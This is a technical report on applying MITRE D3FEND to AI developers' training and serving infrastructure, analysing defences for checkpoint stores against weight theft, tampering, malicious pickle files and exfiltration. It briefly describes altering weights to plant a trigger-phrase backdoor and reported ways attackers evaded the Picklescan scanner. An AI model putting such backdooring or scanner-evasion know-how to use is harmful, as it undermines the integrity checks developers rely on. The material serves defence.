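# Applying MITRE D3FEND to machine-learning training and serving infrastructure

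## How D3FEND links defences to attacks

D3FEND is a free, public knowledge graph of cybersecurity defences. MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, publishes it, and the US National Security Agency (NSA) paid for its development. A knowledge graph stores things and the relations between them, so that software can follow those relations. In D3FEND, the things include attacks, defences, and the digital objects that both act on, such as files, processes and accounts.

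An AI developer that knows some of the ways an attacker might steal its models or take over its machines can use D3FEND to look up defences against each one. Given one attack, D3FEND returns a set of named defensive techniques, each with an identifier that begins with D3 and the object that links it to the attack, such as a password or a file. Software derives these pairs of attacks and defences from separate descriptions of each, rather than MITRE staff writing them one by one, so how much a developer can conclude from the list depends on how the derivation works.

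### The systems an AI developer has to defend

Training and serving a model takes a chain of systems. The developer first collects and stores data, such as text or images. An engineer then submits a training job to a scheduler, software such as Slurm, Kubernetes or Ray that assigns jobs to machines. The scheduler places the job on GPU nodes, which are servers with graphics processors. These nodes read the data and adjust the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The job periodically writes a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, to a checkpoint store so that a crash doesn't lose the whole run. The checkpoint often includes the state of the optimizer, the part of the training program that works out each adjustment. When training ends, the developer loads a finished set of weights onto GPU nodes behind an inference endpoint, a network service that takes inputs, runs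 the model on them and returns the outputs.

Much machine-learning infrastructure is ordinary computing. Checkpoints are usually files, training jobs are processes, schedulers hold access tokens, and endpoints receive web traffic. D3FEND has classes for all of these, so its results for an AI system depend on how well those general classes represent the system's components.

### From patents to an ontology

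The NSA announced D3FEND's release on 22 June 2021 and presented it as the complement to ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of techniques observed in real attacks on ordinary computer systems (NSA, 2021). (MITRE's ATLAS catalogue covers attack techniques against AI systems.) ATT&CK had already given security teams a shared vocabulary for what attackers do, but defenders had nothing as exact for their own work. *Toward a Knowledge Graph of Cybersecurity Countermeasures* (Kaloroumakis and Smith, 2021), a MITRE paper, argues that practitioners needed to know how a product addresses a threat, in engineering terms, and under what circumstances it would work, and that a vendor's claim that it addresses the threat was not enough.

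The team built its vocabulary from the bottom up, mostly from patents. It reviewed more than 500 of them, starting with vendors of detection products because its members knew that field. At first it tried to establish from every document how the technology works, what data goes in and comes out, and how an attacker could get round it. This took too long, and many documents did not contain the answers. But the team noticed that the type of data a technology takes in was key to understanding how it works. For example, a tool that reads network packets and a tool that reads the memory of a running program are different defences, even if their vendors call them the same thing. So the team began to catalogue these inputs in the Digital Artifact Ontology, a formal, machine-readable list of classes of things and the relations between them. D3FEND now uses this ontology to link defences to attacks.

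The first public release was a beta. Version 1.0.0 came out on 20 December 2024, according to MITRE's *D3FEND UI Change Log*, which also covers the ontology. By then the graph had tripled in size since the first release, and two offices of the US Department of Defense had joined the NSA as funders, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *MITRE launches D3FEND 1.0, a milestone in cybersecurity ontology* (2025). The latest version, 1.6.0, came out on 31 August 2026, one month after 1.5.0. Releases add content, but they also rename classes, correct relations and delete duplicates, so a result from one version of D3FEND may not hold in another.

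### What the graph contains

D3FEND groups its defensive techniques under seven tactics, each named for the purpose of a defence. The 2021 paper listed five of them. MITRE added many techniques under Model in October 2022 and added the Restore tactic a year later.

| Tactic | What the defender does | Example technique | Typical relations to an artifact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Works out which systems it has and how they connect | Asset Inventory (D3-AI) | `inventories`, `maps` |
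| Harden | Makes a system harder to attack in advance | Multi-factor Authentication (D3-MFA) | `strengthens`, `encrypts` |
| Detect | Looks for signs of an attacker | Process Analysis (D3-PA) | `monitors`, `analyzes` |
| Isolate | Puts barriers between parts of a system | Network Traffic Filtering (D3-NTF) | `filters`, `restricts` |
| Deceive | Leaves something false for the attacker to find | Decoy File (D3-DF) | `spoofs` |
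| Evict | Removes the attacker's access or foothold | Process Termination (D3-PT) | `terminates`, `deletes` |
| Restore | Returns systems and accounts to a good state | Reissue Credential | `restores` |

The relations in the last column form a hierarchy. In ontology 1.3.0, for example, `monitors` and `analyzes` are both kinds of `detects`, and `filters` is a kind of `isolates`. Almost all of them descend from one general relation, `associated-with`. Many also have a weaker version. For example, `may-access` means only that `accesses` may be true, so a link that relies on it deserves less weight. The verb alone does not show whether an attacker or a defender is acting, since ransomware and administrators both encrypt files.

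The data model centres on the digital artifact, which MITRE's *Digital Artifact* defines as an information-bearing object that is, or is encoded for use with, a digital computer system. Kaloroumakis and Smith chose the word in its archaeological sense, for something that somebody put somewhere. A digital object becomes an artifact once an attacker or a defender interacts with it. The ontology excludes anything that exists in no form inside a computer or a network. It therefore covers a strong password policy, which changes the configuration of machines, but not security awareness training, which touches no machine directly. No query to D3FEND will recommend training or vetting staff, even where either might help.

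Defensive techniques form a tree beneath the tactics. Process Analysis, for instance, heads a group of 12 techniques that analyse the behaviour of running programs, including Process Spawn Analysis, which examines how a program starts. Offensive techniques come from outside catalogues. ATT&CK was the first, and version 1.3.0, released in December 2025, added techniques from ATLAS and from SPARTA, a catalogue of attacks on spacecraft. D3FEND can link an imported technique to defences only after somebody has described which artifacts the technique touches.

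The model's last two kinds of entry are events and weaknesses. Events are things that happen in a system, such as the arrival of a remote command, and they help a defender work out which logs are relevant to an artifact. Weaknesses come from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), MITRE's catalogue of types of software and hardware flaws. D3FEND links a weakness to the artifact in which it can occur, so a developer can find defences by starting from a flaw in their own code instead of from an attack.

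### The inference, step by step

The ontology describes each technique using restrictions, which are statements that everything in one class has a given relation to at least one thing in another class. The security company dogesec reproduces one from the ontology's file, in which the weakness CWE-825 is a `weakness-of` some User Input Function. Here, "some" is the formal term for "at least one".

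Password guessing makes a simple example, and it has nothing to do with AI. ATT&CK gives it the number T1110.001 and files it under Brute Force. D3FEND reaches a defence against it in three steps:

1. The attack has a restriction: password guessing `accesses` some Password.
2. A defence has a restriction: Strong Password Policy (D3-SPP) `strengthens` some Password.
3. Both restrictions end at the class Password, so D3FEND lists the policy against the attack.

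MITRE's change log shows how this link arose. In June 2022 the team revised the restrictions on Brute Force and its subtypes to state more precisely which artifact the attacker accesses. The query that starts from D3-SPP then returned new matches among the password-specific kinds of Brute Force, although the team had edited only the description of the attacks. Kaloroumakis and Smith wanted D3FEND to work this way, with accurate, separate descriptions of attacks, defences and artifacts producing the links without a hand-written table of every pair.

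In general form, for an attack T, a defence D, artifact classes A and B, and any two relations r and s:

```
T  r  some A
D  s  some B
A is the same class as B, or a subclass of B
--------------------------------------------
D3FEND lists D against T
```

A query can do the same work. The one below is a stripped-down version in SPARQL, the standard language for querying graphs of this kind, and it asks for defences against password guessing:

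```
SELECT ?defence ?defenceRelation ?artifact WHERE {
  d3f:T1110.001 rdfs:subClassOf [ owl:onProperty ?attackRelation ;
                                  owl:someValuesFrom ?target ] .
  ?target  rdfs:subClassOf* ?artifact .
  ?defence rdfs:subClassOf [ owl:onProperty ?defenceRelation ;
                             owl:someValuesFrom ?artifact ] .
  ?defence rdfs:subClassOf* d3f:DefensiveTechnique .
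}
```

The first pattern finds the artifact that the attack touches. The second finds that artifact's parent classes; the asterisk means "any number of steps, including none", so the artifact itself is included. The third finds everything with a restriction on any of these classes, and the last keeps only the defences.

D3FEND's class hierarchy can link a defence to a digital artifact through the artifact's parent class. MITRE's *D3FEND CAD User Guide*, the manual for a diagram editor that runs on the ontology, gives an example with a sensor in place of a defensive technique. File System Sensor has the restriction `monitors` some File, and Executable Binary, the class for compiled programs, is a subclass of File. A user who asks which sensors can watch an executable binary therefore gets File System Sensor, even though no restriction connects the two directly.

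The range of defences a query returns depends on where it starts in the hierarchy and whether it moves up or down. Kaloroumakis and Smith give the example of the configuration file of a Linux background service. The classes above it are, from narrowest to broadest, service configuration files, system configuration files, configuration files and File. A query about files in general can return the defences for every kind of file below. A query about that one configuration file can return its own defences and, by moving up, the more general ones. Each step up adds defences written for a wider class, and some of them will fit the particular file badly. If the query also moves down from the attack's artifact, it adds defences for narrower classes, so an attack on files in general is matched with a defence that protects only configuration files.

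D3FEND treats parts differently from kinds. A page, for example, is part of a document but not a kind of document. The ontology has a relation called `modifies-part`, meant for the rule that modifying a part also modifies the whole. MITRE notes that this sort of reasoning is still under evaluation and that current inferences don't use it. An attack on one component therefore doesn't automatically inherit the defences of the larger object through that rule.

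### What an inferred relationship means

An inferred relationship means that the attack and the defence act on the same kind of object, or on kinds that the hierarchy connects. These relationships narrow a long catalogue to techniques that at least act on the relevant kinds of object, and because the relations are named, a reader can see why each technique is included.

D3FEND can link a defence to an attack even when the two act on different objects. The restriction on Strong Password Policy requires that the policy strengthen at least one password, and the restriction on password guessing requires that the attacker try at least one. A company can enforce a strict policy on staff accounts and leave the factory password on a router. Both restrictions hold and D3FEND shows the link, but the attacker can still get in through the router.

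The step through the hierarchy is even looser. "Monitors some File" would be true of a sensor that watched only log files, so it does not follow that the sensor monitors executables. MITRE says only that an executable binary *can* be monitored in this way. The inference is a sensible way to find candidates, but an engineer still has to check each one against the product and its settings.

The link also does not mean that the defence works. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that D3FEND does not prescribe countermeasures, rank them or describe how effective they are, and that the mappings from defence to attack "are fundamentally generalizations". In credential stuffing, for example, the attacker takes passwords leaked from one service and tries them on another. A long password does not help if its owner used it on both services, yet a link through the class Password would look the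 same as it does for password guessing, where length helps a great deal.

D3FEND's article on each technique contains some of the missing detail. MITRE's *Process Spawn Analysis*, for example, warns that a tool that does not check a program's full path can confuse it with another program that the system finds first, and that some operating systems can start processes without the usual mechanism. The list of inferred relationships includes neither warning. For Process Code Segment Verification, which compares a running program's machine code with a trusted reference, Kaloroumakis and Smith say buyers should ask vendors when the product reads the code, whether the reference is stored on the machine under attack, and what happens when the two disagree. Products that differ widely on these points count as the same technique, so they get the same links.

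A defence's presence in the catalogue is also weak evidence that it works. By the paper's own account, about 40 per cent of US patented inventions go unused, and the team set out to record every approach, practised or not. The paper offers modest evidence for the model itself. MITRE's own experts liked the alpha version, and the team found it easy to add new techniques consistently. The two MITRE researchers wrote that the model still needed to be validated by successful use in practice. None of this early evidence measured whether the defences that D3FEND lists against an attack actually reduce it.

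D3FEND's mappings can include false links and omit real ones. In January 2023 MITRE fixed a fault in the mapping queries that had produced spurious and redundant links, and in the same release corrected a wrongly defined inverse of `accesses` that had caused reasoning errors. Missing links are harder to spot, because an empty result looks the same whether no defence exists or nobody has yet described the attack. For example, D3FEND has two *Steal Web Session Cookie* pages, one for the ATT&CK technique and one for the ATLAS technique, though the theft is much the same in both. The ATT&CK page shows a graph of inferred relationships, while the ATLAS page has only a notice that the technique has no artifacts "(yet)".

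MITRE suggests one use that suits links of this strength. A buyer takes the defensive techniques that a vendor claims its product implements, follows D3FEND's inferred links back to the related attacks, and builds a test plan from them. The buyer treats each link as a hypothesis and tests it to get the evidence that D3FEND lacks.

### Exact, broad and absent matches

Every link passes through an artifact class, so the first question about any part of an AI developer's infrastructure is whether D3FEND has a class for it. This report uses three ratings, which are not MITRE's, to cover the possible answers.

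An **exact** match means that D3FEND has a class for the object itself. In an example from outside AI, stolen cookies match Session Cookie, which is in MITRE's list of artifact classes as of 24 August 2026. Defences with a restriction on that class are about that object, and are easy to tell apart from those that come from parent classes.

A **broad** match means that D3FEND has only a more general class for the object. The 2021 paper describes how the team deliberately defined Kernel, the core of an operating system, and left out Microsoft's term for the Windows kernel so that the class would also cover Linux. Users who need more detail can add subclasses. A broad match still returns defences, many of which may be good, but it cannot distinguish the object from others in the same class. It therefore misses whatever is specific to that object and may return defences that make no sense for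 it.

An object is **absent** when D3FEND has no usable class for it. This includes objects that fit only a class as general as Digital Artifact, which covers almost everything on a computer and so doesn't narrow down the defences. The inference has no starting point for an absent object, so an engineer has to choose defences by other means or extend the ontology.

The ratings cover only how well a D3FEND class matches an object. A class can match exactly and still have no restrictions that lead to it, and a query then returns only what the parent classes supply. Each rating therefore needs a second check of which attacks and defences connect to the class in the version in use.

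## Checkpoint stores

An AI developer's checkpoint store is usually a shared file system or a cloud storage service. An attacker who copies a full set of weights can run the model elsewhere, and one who changes the weights can affect every system that later loads them. ATT&CK has entries that fit both attacks, and D3FEND has classes for most of the objects involved, so the store is a reasonable place to start testing the method.

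### How developers write, copy and read checkpoints

A large model does not fit in the memory of one graphics processor (GPU), so a training job spreads its weights over many. To save a checkpoint, every process writes its piece of the model to a separate file, called a shard, and one process writes a small index of which shard holds which part. Many developers save first to fast disks close to the GPUs, because slow writes can leave expensive GPUs idle. A background program then copies the shards to a shared file system or to object storage, a cloud service such as Amazon S3 that keeps data as named objects in containers called buckets. The job marks the checkpoint as complete only when all the shards have arrived.

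The developer deletes most old checkpoints but keeps some milestones, often with a backup in another region. Before the model goes into service, a conversion job creates a serving copy by dropping the optimizer's state, rearranging the shards to suit the serving machines, and often rounding the weights to a shorter number format. Adam, a common optimizer, keeps two extra numbers for every weight, so a training checkpoint can be several times larger than the serving copy. A thief needs only the serving copy to run the model.

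Many people and programs outside the model's own team can read a checkpoint. The training job reads its latest one when it restarts after a crash. Evaluation jobs, later training stages, conversion jobs and inference servers all read weights too, usually through service accounts, which belong to programs instead of people. Researchers may have access through their own accounts. Cloud and storage administrators can often read the store as well, or give themselves permission to. (Once a GPU node has loaded the weights into memory, the store's permissions no longer protect that copy.)

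MITRE's list of artifact classes, as of 24 August 2026, covers the store's surroundings better than its contents:

| Object | Closest D3FEND class | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Bucket | Cloud Storage | Exact |
| Engineer's cloud account | Cloud User Account | Exact |
| Account of a training or serving job | Service Account | Exact |
| Key that encrypts the store | Cryptographic Key | Exact |
| Disk snapshot that includes checkpoints | Storage Snapshot | Exact |
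| Code that rebuilds a saved Python object | Deserialization Function | Exact |
| Shard, index or whole checkpoint | File | Broad |

The last row matters most, because the checkpoint is what the attacker wants. The Aerospace Corporation's *File*, a page that reproduces D3FEND's entry for the SPARTA catalogue, gives the whole definition as "A file maintained in computer-readable form," which does not distinguish a model checkpoint from any other file. A shard on a cluster's file system is plainly a file, but an operating system does not treat an object in a bucket as one, and D3FEND has no class for a stored cloud object. An engineer who classes the object as a File will get some defences, such as local file permissions, that do not exist in a bucket.

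### Theft with a stolen cloud account

ATT&CK covers theft from a store of this kind under T1530, *Data from Cloud Storage*, which describes two ways attackers gain access. Sometimes the owner has misconfigured the storage so that the public or too many users can read it. In other cases, the attacker finds leaked credentials, for instance in a source code repository or a log. A developer can search for and close public buckets, but a request made with a leaked credential looks like any other request from that account.

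Attackers do use stolen accounts this way. MITRE's *Valid Accounts* (2020, last revised May 2026) records that the attackers behind the 2025 wiper attacks in Poland used credentials stolen from on-premises systems to get into cloud services, and that the hacking group APT28 collected email through Office 365 service accounts with Global Administrator privileges. Neither case involved model weights, but a careless developer might also give a training job a service account with broad rights.

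*Data from Cloud Storage*, by the security company Red Canary, describes how an attacker with a stolen account in Microsoft's cloud may first map the storage services with a tool such as AzureHound, then gain an administrator role and use it to extract the storage account's access keys. Those keys open the storage directly, so locking the stolen account does not stop the theft. The developer must also replace the keys.

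The theft of a checkpoint therefore takes several steps, each with its own ATT&CK technique:

| Step | ATT&CK technique | D3FEND's result |
|---|---|---|
| Log in with the stolen account | Cloud Accounts (T1078.004) | Inferred relationships |
| List the stored objects | Cloud Storage Object Discovery (T1619) | Inferred relationships |
| Read the checkpoint | Data from Cloud Storage (T1530) | None |
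| Send it to another cloud service | Exfiltration to Cloud Storage (T1567.002) | Inferred relationships |

D3FEND lists no defences for the step in which an attacker reads checkpoints from cloud storage (T1530). On version 0.26.1 of the site (23 September 2026), the page for MITRE's *Data from Cloud Storage* has only a notice that the technique has no defined artifacts yet. The pages for *Cloud Accounts*, *Cloud Storage Object Discovery* and *Exfiltration to Cloud Storage* all have graphs of inferred relationships, so a developer who breaks the theft into steps can find defences for what happens before and after the read.

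The gap exists because T1530 lacks a restriction such as "accesses some Cloud Storage". The ontology already has a Cloud Storage class, so adding that one line would connect the attack to every defence with a restriction on Cloud Storage or its parent classes. MITRE's change log shows that version 1.4.0, in March 2026, added restrictions for several other cloud attacks, including the creation of snapshots, temporary elevated access and changes to cloud firewalls.

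The stolen account has an exact match in MITRE's data from April 2026, where Cloud Accounts `uses` some Cloud User Account. The same data links Additional Cloud Roles (T1098.003), in which the attacker gives an account more rights, to a different class, Global User Account. An engineer tracing the theft should look up both classes, because an attacker whose stolen account can't read the weights may use an administrator's rights to give it access.

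MITRE also links attacks to defences without going through artifacts. ATT&CK lists mitigations for many attacks, and MITRE's *attack mitigations* maps each mitigation to D3FEND techniques. One of ATT&CK's mitigations for T1530 is Audit, which here means regularly checking who can read the storage. *Attack mitigations* maps Audit to Domain Account Monitoring, Local Account Monitoring and System File Analysis, none of which examines the permissions on a bucket. MITRE notes beside the entry that Audit is broad, and in this case the mapping loses the original advice to check who has access.

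A closer public mapping, *T1530 Data from Cloud Storage* from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, lists User Access Review for the technique and recommends automated reviews of storage permissions. These reviews suit a checkpoint store because researchers change teams and old service accounts keep their permissions.

D3FEND infers no list of countermeasures for T1530, but an engineer can still choose techniques from its catalogue by hand. The table below lists techniques chosen this way to counter a thief with a stolen cloud credential, based on each technique's general purpose in the August 2026 catalogue.

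| Technique | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| User Account Permissions (D3-UAP) | Useful | Fewer accounts can read weights, so fewer stolen accounts matter |
| Token Binding (D3-TB) | Useful | A stolen token fails on the thief's own machine |
| Credential Rotation (D3-CRO) | Useful | Replaces keys that the thief has extracted |
| Network Resource Access Mediation (D3-NRAM) | Useful | Can refuse requests from outside the developer's network |
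| User Data Transfer Analysis (D3-UDTA) | Useful | Can flag an account that suddenly moves terabytes |
| Job Function Access Pattern Analysis (D3-JFAPA) | Useful | Can flag an account in the finance team that reads weights |
| Multi-factor Authentication (D3-MFA) | Generic | Protects engineers' logins, but programs and access keys usually bypass it |
| Data Inventory (D3-DI) | Generic | Finds forgotten copies, but does not protect them |
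| Disk Encryption (D3-DENCR) | Irrelevant | Protects a stolen drive, not data that a valid account requests |
| Strong Password Policy (D3-SPP) | Irrelevant | The thief has the credential and does not have to guess it |

The catalogue contains good defenses against checkpoint theft, but anyone who relies on the inference will miss them because T1530 lacks the necessary restriction.

### Tampering with stored weights

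An attacker with write access to a checkpoint can replace it with an older or weaker model, or alter the weights so that the model misbehaves when its input contains a chosen phrase. If the file format allows it, they can also add code that runs when somebody loads the file.

Stored Data Manipulation (T1565.001) is the nearest ATT&CK technique to checkpoint tampering. MITRE's *Data Manipulation* page includes custom file formats among the targets, which covers checkpoints. It says that for complex systems an attacker would likely need special expertise and perhaps specialised software. This fits a hidden change to the weights, since the attacker has to know how the model works and test the result, but adding code to a file takes far less skill. MITRE lists the technique's platforms as Linux, Windows and macOS, while T1530 covers cloud platforms. ATT&CK therefore classifies the tampering under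 operating systems even when the checkpoint is in a cloud bucket.

D3FEND does list defences against stored data manipulation. In 2025, MITRE's *Stored Data Manipulation* on the preview version of the site showed eight, all inferred from one restriction, that the attack `modifies` some File. The current page, on site version 0.26.1, still has inferred relationships, though its list may have changed. The middle column below gives each defence's relation to File.

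| Defence | Relation | Rating for a checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Remote File Access Mediation (D3-RFAM) | `isolates` | Useful: limits who can write to the store |
| File Integrity Monitoring (D3-FIM) | `analyzes` | Useful: a finished checkpoint should never change |
| Restore File (D3-RF) | `restores` | Useful: brings back an untouched copy |
| Local File Permissions (D3-LFP) | `restricts` | Useful on a cluster's file system, but not in a bucket |
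| File Encryption (D3-FE) | `encrypts` | Generic: depends on who holds the key |
| File Analysis (D3-FA) | `analyzes` | Generic: does not specify what to look for in weights |
| File Eviction (D3-FEV) | `deletes` | Generic: removes the bad copy after somebody finds it |
| Decoy File (D3-DF) | `spoofs` | Irrelevant: altering a file that no job loads achieves nothing |

The inferred links use only the weaker verbs, such as `may-detect` for File Integrity Monitoring. Four of the eight results are useful, which is decent for a class as broad as File, but none of the eight is specific to models, and a developer would get the same list for a spreadsheet.

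The D3FEND page for the parent technique, T1565 (*Data Manipulation*), gives a different list. T1565 also covers data in transit, so the page links it to Network Traffic with the relation `may-modify`, and the results include defences that analyse traffic. One of these, User Geolocation Logon Pattern Analysis, looks for logins from unusual places. It doesn't show whether a stored checkpoint has changed, but it could catch the thief with the stolen cloud account, for whom D3FEND lists no defences at the moment of theft.

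### Encryption, access rules, integrity checks and decoys

Cloud services commonly encrypt stored objects and decrypt them for any caller with permission to read, so a thief using a stolen account with that permission receives readable weights. Encryption hinders this thief when a separate key service holds the key under its own permissions, because the account then needs permission to use the key as well as to read the object. This setup also shuts out storage administrators who have no right to use the key, and each use of the key can leave a log entry.

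Encryption does less against tampering than some advice implies. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1565.001 Stored Data Manipulation* describes encryption as a protection for integrity, and argues that it makes tailored changes harder. It does stop an attacker without the key from editing a few weights inside an encrypted shard. But an attacker with write access can still delete the shard or replace it with an old one, and one with a training job's account can usually encrypt a new file as the job would.

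Access mediation, which checks each request before it reaches the data, is the strongest of the file defences for a checkpoint store if the rules are narrow. A developer can block everyone's everyday accounts from reading weights. Engineers instead start jobs that read them, and a second person must approve any export. The developer can also let training jobs create new checkpoints without letting them overwrite finished ones, which they don't need to do.

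Narrow access rules still fail if an attacker takes over a permitted account. The job that loads weights for serving must be able to read all of them, and the mediator can't distinguish that job from an attacker using its token. In that case, limits on where the token works, such as Token Binding or a rule that admits only requests from the serving network, matter more than the list of permitted accounts.

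Integrity checks suit checkpoints better than most files because a finished checkpoint never needs to change, so any edit is a reason to investigate. Many other files change in normal use, and a monitor that reports every change to them produces many unimportant alerts. The job that writes a checkpoint usually computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the file's contents, for each shard as it writes it, then signs a list of the hashes. Every program that loads the checkpoint checks the signature and the hashes. A processor core that hashes 1 GB a second would need about 33 minutes for a 2 TB checkpoint, but 500 servers that each check their own 4 GB shard at the same speed would need four seconds.

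The list of hashes must be stored somewhere the attacker can't write. If the shards and their hashes share a bucket and a set of permissions, an attacker can change both. A matching hash also shows only that the file hasn't changed since the job saved it. If an attacker controls the training job, or altered the checkpoint from which it resumed, the bad weights will have a correct hash.

A decoy checkpoint applies D3FEND's Decoy File technique to a checkpoint store. The Aerospace Corporation's *Decoy File*, a copy of the D3FEND entry, defines a decoy file as one created to deceive an adversary. The developer puts a false checkpoint in the store under a believable name, and no real job reads it. Any read is therefore a strong warning, even from a stolen but valid account, against which access rules are weakest.

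A convincing decoy checkpoint has to resemble a real one in size and content. A thief who lists the bucket sees object sizes and would notice a decoy of a few megabytes among terabyte-scale checkpoints. Random bytes of the right size would look normal in the listing, but a careful thief can download one shard and check whether the numbers look like weights. Renamed weights from an old model of no value would pass that test. The developer also has to exclude backup and inventory programs from the alert, because they read everything and would set off false alarms. A thief who already knows the path of the real checkpoint, as a former employee might, has no reason to touch the decoy.

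For checkpoint stores, D3FEND matches decoy files to the wrong attack. MITRE's April 2026 data still has Decoy File `spoofs` File, so the technique is listed against tampering, where it is of little use. It would help against theft, but T1530 (Data from Cloud Storage) has no artifacts in the data, so D3FEND's inference can't match Decoy File to it.

### Model files that run code

Some checkpoints contain code that runs when they are loaded. Python's standard format for saving objects, pickle, stores instructions for rebuilding an object, and these can import a function by name and call it. The calls normally just recreate the model's data structures, but an attacker can add one that starts a shell or downloads malware, and Python will run it while loading the file. PyTorch, the most widely used framework for training models, has long used pickle in its saved files.

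ATLAS lists this attack as AML.T0112.001. MITRE's *AI Artifacts*, the D3FEND page for it, names pickle as an unsafe format and notes that one malicious file in a model registry may affect many systems that fetch it. A training cluster is exposed in the same way because hundreds of nodes may load one checkpoint within minutes. The page lists no defences because it has no D3FEND artifacts.

An engineer can find some defences in D3FEND by choosing a class for the pickle file. Classed as a File, it gets the same eight defences as any other tampered file. Classed as an Executable File, it also gets Dynamic Analysis, because MITRE's data connects that technique to executables. Dynamic Analysis runs a suspicious file in a controlled environment and observes what it does. The second class is technically awkward, since a pickle needs Python to interpret it and an operating system would not treat it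 as a program. But it gives better advice, because it treats the file as something that might run code.

Many developers and model-sharing sites use scanners, which read a checkpoint's pickle instructions without running them and look for dangerous imports. In D3FEND's terms, this is a kind of File Analysis. Scanners catch careless attacks, but an attacker can keep changing a file until it passes a public scanner. A scanner that uses a list of forbidden functions also misses any harmful function not on the list, and Python libraries contain many functions that can run other code.

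Scanners can also fail because they read a file differently from the program that later loads it. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face that Picklescan, a widely used scanner, had not flagged. The attackers had packed the files in an unusual archive format and damaged the pickle instructions after the malicious part, so Python ran the malicious part before it reached the damage. Later in 2025 another security company, JFrog, described three more ways to evade Picklescan. In one, an error in the archive's checksums stopped the scan, but PyTorch could still load the file.

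PyTorch has a loading mode that permits only a short list of functions, and made it the default in version 2.6, released in January 2025. This is a better design than blocking a list of forbidden functions, because any function not on the permitted list is rejected. In April 2025, however, PyTorch's maintainers disclosed a flaw (CVE-2025-32434) that let a malicious file run code even in this mode in versions up to 2.5.1. A few evaluation machines still running those versions can therefore remain vulnerable after the main cluster has been upgraded.

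The alternative is a format that can't contain instructions, such as Safetensors, which Hugging Face developed. A Safetensors file begins with the length of its header, followed by the header, which gives the name, type, shape and position of each block of numbers in plain text. The rest of the file is the numbers. A program that loads the file copies them into memory and executes nothing from the file.

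Converting a pickle checkpoint to safetensors resembles content disarm and reconstruction, a method that email gateways apply to incoming documents that may be hostile. The gateway extracts the text and images and builds a clean document without macros or other active parts. MITRE added techniques for this method to D3FEND in version 1.1.0 (April 2025). The August 2026 catalogue includes Content Format Conversion (D3-CFC), Content Rebuild (D3-CNR) and Content Excision (D3-CNE). Checkpoint conversion fits Content Format Conversion best because it keeps the numbers, discards everything else, and writes the result in a format without active content.

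The conversion therefore counts under two conditions. First, the converter must not load the pickle in the ordinary way, or the malicious code will run on the converter. It should use PyTorch's restricted mode on a machine with no network access or credentials, and the developer should discard that machine's state afterwards. Second, the developer must block the old format from then on. File Format Verification (D3-FFV) describes a suitable check, which would confirm that a file with a safetensors name has that structure before the store accepts it.

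Converting a checkpoint to safetensors does not change the weights, so any hidden behaviour an attacker has trained into the model remains. Many models also come with Python files that define their architecture, and a loader that runs those files brings back the risk of executing malicious code, which safetensors had removed. A training checkpoint may also contain other Python objects, such as the settings of the learning-rate schedule, which the developer has to save in another plain format.

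D3FEND lists this method as Content Format Conversion, but an engineer who didn't already know it would not find it by looking up the attack. The eight defences against Stored Data Manipulation do not include it, and the ATLAS entry for malicious models has no links at all.

### Why the size of a checkpoint matters

A checkpoint is much larger than most stolen files, which helps the defender because it takes longer to copy out. The weights of a model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, take up 2 TB, or 16 trillion bits. Moving them takes 16,000 seconds (about 4.4 hours) at 1 Gbit/s and 1.6 million seconds (18.5 days) at 10 Mbit/s.

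| Outbound rate | Weights at 2 bytes each (2 TB) | Weights at half a byte each (0.5 TB) | Customer database (1 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 27 minutes | 7 minutes | Under 1 second |
| 1 Gbit/s | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours | 8 seconds |
| 10 Mbit/s | 18.5 days | 4.6 days | 13 minutes |

The last column shows why the transfer rate gets less attention in ordinary security practice. A cap of 10 Mbit/s barely delays the theft of a customer database, but it gives the developer more than two weeks to notice the theft of the weights. The third column shows what a thief gains by first rounding the weights to four bits each, which somewhat reduces the model's quality. Even then the transfer takes days, and the rounding requires a large job on the developer's machines.

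The cap has to apply to total traffic leaving the protected network. If the developer limits each machine to 10 Mbit/s, a thief who controls a hundred of them can send 1 Gbit/s and finish in 4.4 hours. The cap belongs at the boundary between the systems that hold weights and the internet, because a cap at the store would slow GPU nodes that must load terabytes quickly. Some AI developers have announced limits of this kind.

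An attacker can bypass the boundary by telling the cloud service to copy the checkpoint straight into another customer's account, which ATT&CK lists as Transfer Data to Cloud Account (T1537). The data then stays inside the provider's network, so the developer needs a storage policy that forbids such copies. A person with physical access can also bypass the boundary by carrying 2 TB out on a portable drive.

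Detection is the usual substitute for a cap. MITRE's *Multi-Platform Cloud Storage Exfiltration Behavior Chain* (2025), ATT&CK's advice on detecting T1530, looks for a spike in reads by a new account or role, followed by an unusual volume of data from Amazon's storage to addresses outside the company. It suggests correlating these events over a window such as ten minutes. In that time, a thief can move 75 GB at 1 Gbit/s, which should stand out, but only 750 MB at 10 Mbit/s, which may be hard to distinguish from software updates and shared files. ATT&CK lists staying below such thresholds as a technique, Data Transfer Size Limits (T1030).

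A cap and a detector therefore work best together. To avoid triggering the alarm, a thief has to go so slowly that the theft takes weeks, and during that time a decoy, an access review or a routine key change may expose or interrupt it.

D3FEND's catalogue of 24 August 2026 has techniques for monitoring how much data moves but none for capping it. User Data Transfer Analysis and Per Host Download-Upload Ratio Analysis (D3-PHDURA) both analyze data volume, and Inbound Session Volume Analysis (D3-ISVA) does so for incoming traffic. The closest entry to a control that stops data from leaving is Outbound Traffic Filtering (D3-OTF), but a filter decides whether a connection may pass, and a cap limits how fast a permitted connection can send data. An engineer could stretch D3-OTF to cover rate limits, but the entry would give a reader no reason to think of one. This omission is serious for a checkpoint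 store because a cap on total outbound volume is one of the few controls that still works after a thief has obtained a valid account and found the right bucket.

### Scorecard

| Attack on the store | Artifact class used | Defences returned | Useful | Version or date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft: Data from Cloud Storage (T1530) | None | 0 | 0 | Site 0.26.1, September 2026 |
| Tampering: Stored Data Manipulation (T1565.001) | File | 8 | 4 | Preview site, 2025 |
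| Malicious model file: AI Artifacts (AML.T0112.001) | None | 0 | 0 | Ontology 1.3.0 or later |

The zeros come from missing restrictions, which MITRE or an outside contributor could add. Even then, the inference would not account for three facts about checkpoints that determine which controls are worth deploying.

D3FEND does not account for a checkpoint's value, so it returns the same defences for the final weights of a flagship model as for those of an abandoned experiment. MITRE added properties for the impact and likelihood of a risk in version 1.1.0, and users of its diagram editor can attach them to an attack, but these properties do not change which defences D3FEND returns.

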